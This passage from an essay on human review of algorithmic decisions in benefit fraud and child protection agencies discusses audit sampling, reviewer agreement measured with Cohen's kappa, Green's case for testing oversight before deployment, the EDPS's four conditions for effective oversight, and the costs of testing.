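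The EDPS checklist gives 10% of the log as an example sampling rate. Here a simple 10% sample would contain about 950 confirmed flags and only 50 overrides. Sampling equal numbers from each group would need fewer than half as many files and give a better estimate for the overrides. The auditors should also check some people the software never flagged, as DWP does in its random checks on benefit advances, or they will learn nothing about the cases it missed.

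Auditing after the fact has a weakness, which the EDPS also points out. By the time an auditor finds a wrongly confirmed flag, the claimant may have gone months without money, and people whose files aren't in the sample get no help from the audit. When an audit finds a pattern, such as wrong flags on people who share an address with a sibling, the agency should therefore reopen every similar case.

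The log should record the reviewer's first judgement, when the score appeared, how long she spent, her final decision and her reasons. The time spent is useful mainly as a warning. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds on each file when her colleagues take ten minutes may be unusually quick, or may not be reading the files. Giving her and her colleagues the same 50 files will help to show which. Comparing their ordinary work won't, because some of them may get easier cases.

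### When there is no right answer

These methods work only if someone knows the correct answer. Nobody can plant a test case in which a man's jealousy is wrongly scored as "very intense" if officers can't agree on what that means. An accuracy figure for such judgements would only measure how often reviewers agreed with whoever wrote the answer key, so an agency shouldn't publish one.

It can still measure whether reviewers agree with one another. They must judge the same files separately and without the score, since two people who both copy the score will agree every time. Some agreement will also be due to chance. If two officers each mark 80% of men as very jealous, they would agree on 68% of files (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if they chose at random. If they actually agree on 76%, they have covered only a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

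(76 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.25

Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. A value of 0.25 would mean that the result depends heavily on which officer a woman sees. A high value would show that officers apply the same standard, but that standard could still be a poor one.

An agency can also check whether reviewers' written reasons refer to the particular case. It could give an auditor one reason and five case files, and ask which file the reason belongs to. "High level of risk, protective action appropriate" would fit all five, so the auditor would be right only about a fifth of the time, by guessing. "He waited outside her workplace on three evenings" would be easy to match. A specific reason can still be a bad one, or one the reviewer found after already deciding on the basis of the score, but the person concerned can at least dispute it.

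If reviewers keep disagreeing, more training may not help. The EDPS recommends giving them criteria for what counts as a good decision when there is no objective answer. If they disagree about how much danger justifies removing a child, the legislature or the agency's leaders should choose those criteria, not a trainer.

### Green's case for proving it first

Few governments have required tests like these. Green's survey of 41 policies on human oversight found that 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined that word precisely, and no policy required an agency to test before deployment how well people and software worked together. The survey dates from 2022, so it doesn't cover the ICO's more detailed draft.

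Green thinks the policies are based on a mistake. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He cites police officers in London who judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. His argument is weaker when the reviewer has information the software lacks, as child protection workers do after listening to a caller.

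He proposes that an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions should first justify using it at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban however accurate they became. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
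|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The agency would then have to show that the planned review works. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, then running experiments with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring the review after its launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already have to publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

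### The EDPS's four conditions

The EDPS is more hopeful about human oversight. Its 2025 paper, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have a practical way to intervene, access to the information needed to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning she is actually trying to prevent harm.

The paper has good evidence that the last condition matters. In experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, the European Commission's research centre found that participants were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with benefit claims and sent out debt notices, staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but many processed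 notices without proper review because managers had set volume targets.

All four conditions are necessary, but a review that meets them may still fail. A conscientious reviewer with plenty of time and authority could miss half of the wrong scores because she finds them plausible. An agency can use the conditions to rule out hopeless arrangements cheaply before testing the rest.

Green and the EDPS disagree less than this contrast suggests. The EDPS also says that human oversight can't fix a fundamentally flawed system, and it cites Green in recommending public evaluation and approval before deployment. The main difference is that Green would presume a review doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise, while the EDPS concentrates on how to improve one. The EDPS checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, so an agency could leave most of the boxes empty and carry on.

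The EDPS checklist says that software needing frequent correction should not go into use. This seems right for software that recommends decisions, but it would be too strict for software that only picks files for an official to read. Even if 86% of its flags were wrong, such software could still find fraud seven times as often as a random check. The test for it should be whether a flag causes people any harm before the official has read the file.

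### What testing costs, and what to compare it with

The tests in Green's proposal needn't be expensive, though cost is the most obvious objection to it. If the imagined benefits office had ten reviewers and gave each 60 planted cases, the test would take 150 hours. Checking the office's 11,400 flags properly would take 2,850 hours, so the test would add about 5%. A small council might struggle to design a good experiment, but councils that use the same software could share one, as long as each still checked its own staff.

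Public approval is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because voters may approve a bad tool, particularly one that will mostly score people with little political influence. It is better at exposing choices about values, such as how many false alarms the agency will accept to find one more case of fraud. Waiting for approval also delays good tools. If a tool prevents child injuries, as the one in Grimon and Mills's trial seems to have done, a year's delay could mean more injured children.

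Having officials decide without an algorithm isn't necessarily safer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people working without the AI did much better than its users when the AI was wrong, but worse overall. Green argues that an agency can reject an algorithm and still make other reforms. That is fair, but those reforms need testing too.

A proper test would compare officials alone, the software alone, and officials who can see the score. An agency could have its officials judge a few hundred settled cases twice, with and without the score, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathology experts. Ideally, half the officials would see the score the first time and the other half the second time, so that practice doesn't look like a benefit of the software.

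Suppose officials working alone get 70% of cases right, the software alone gets 78%, and officials who see the software's score get 75%. The score helps the officials, but their review makes the results worse than the software's alone. Before removing the officials, the agency should compare the types of errors that they and the software make, because the software's errors might include far more honest people losing their benefits. It could also repeat the test with officials allowed to clear people the software flagged but not to flag anyone new.
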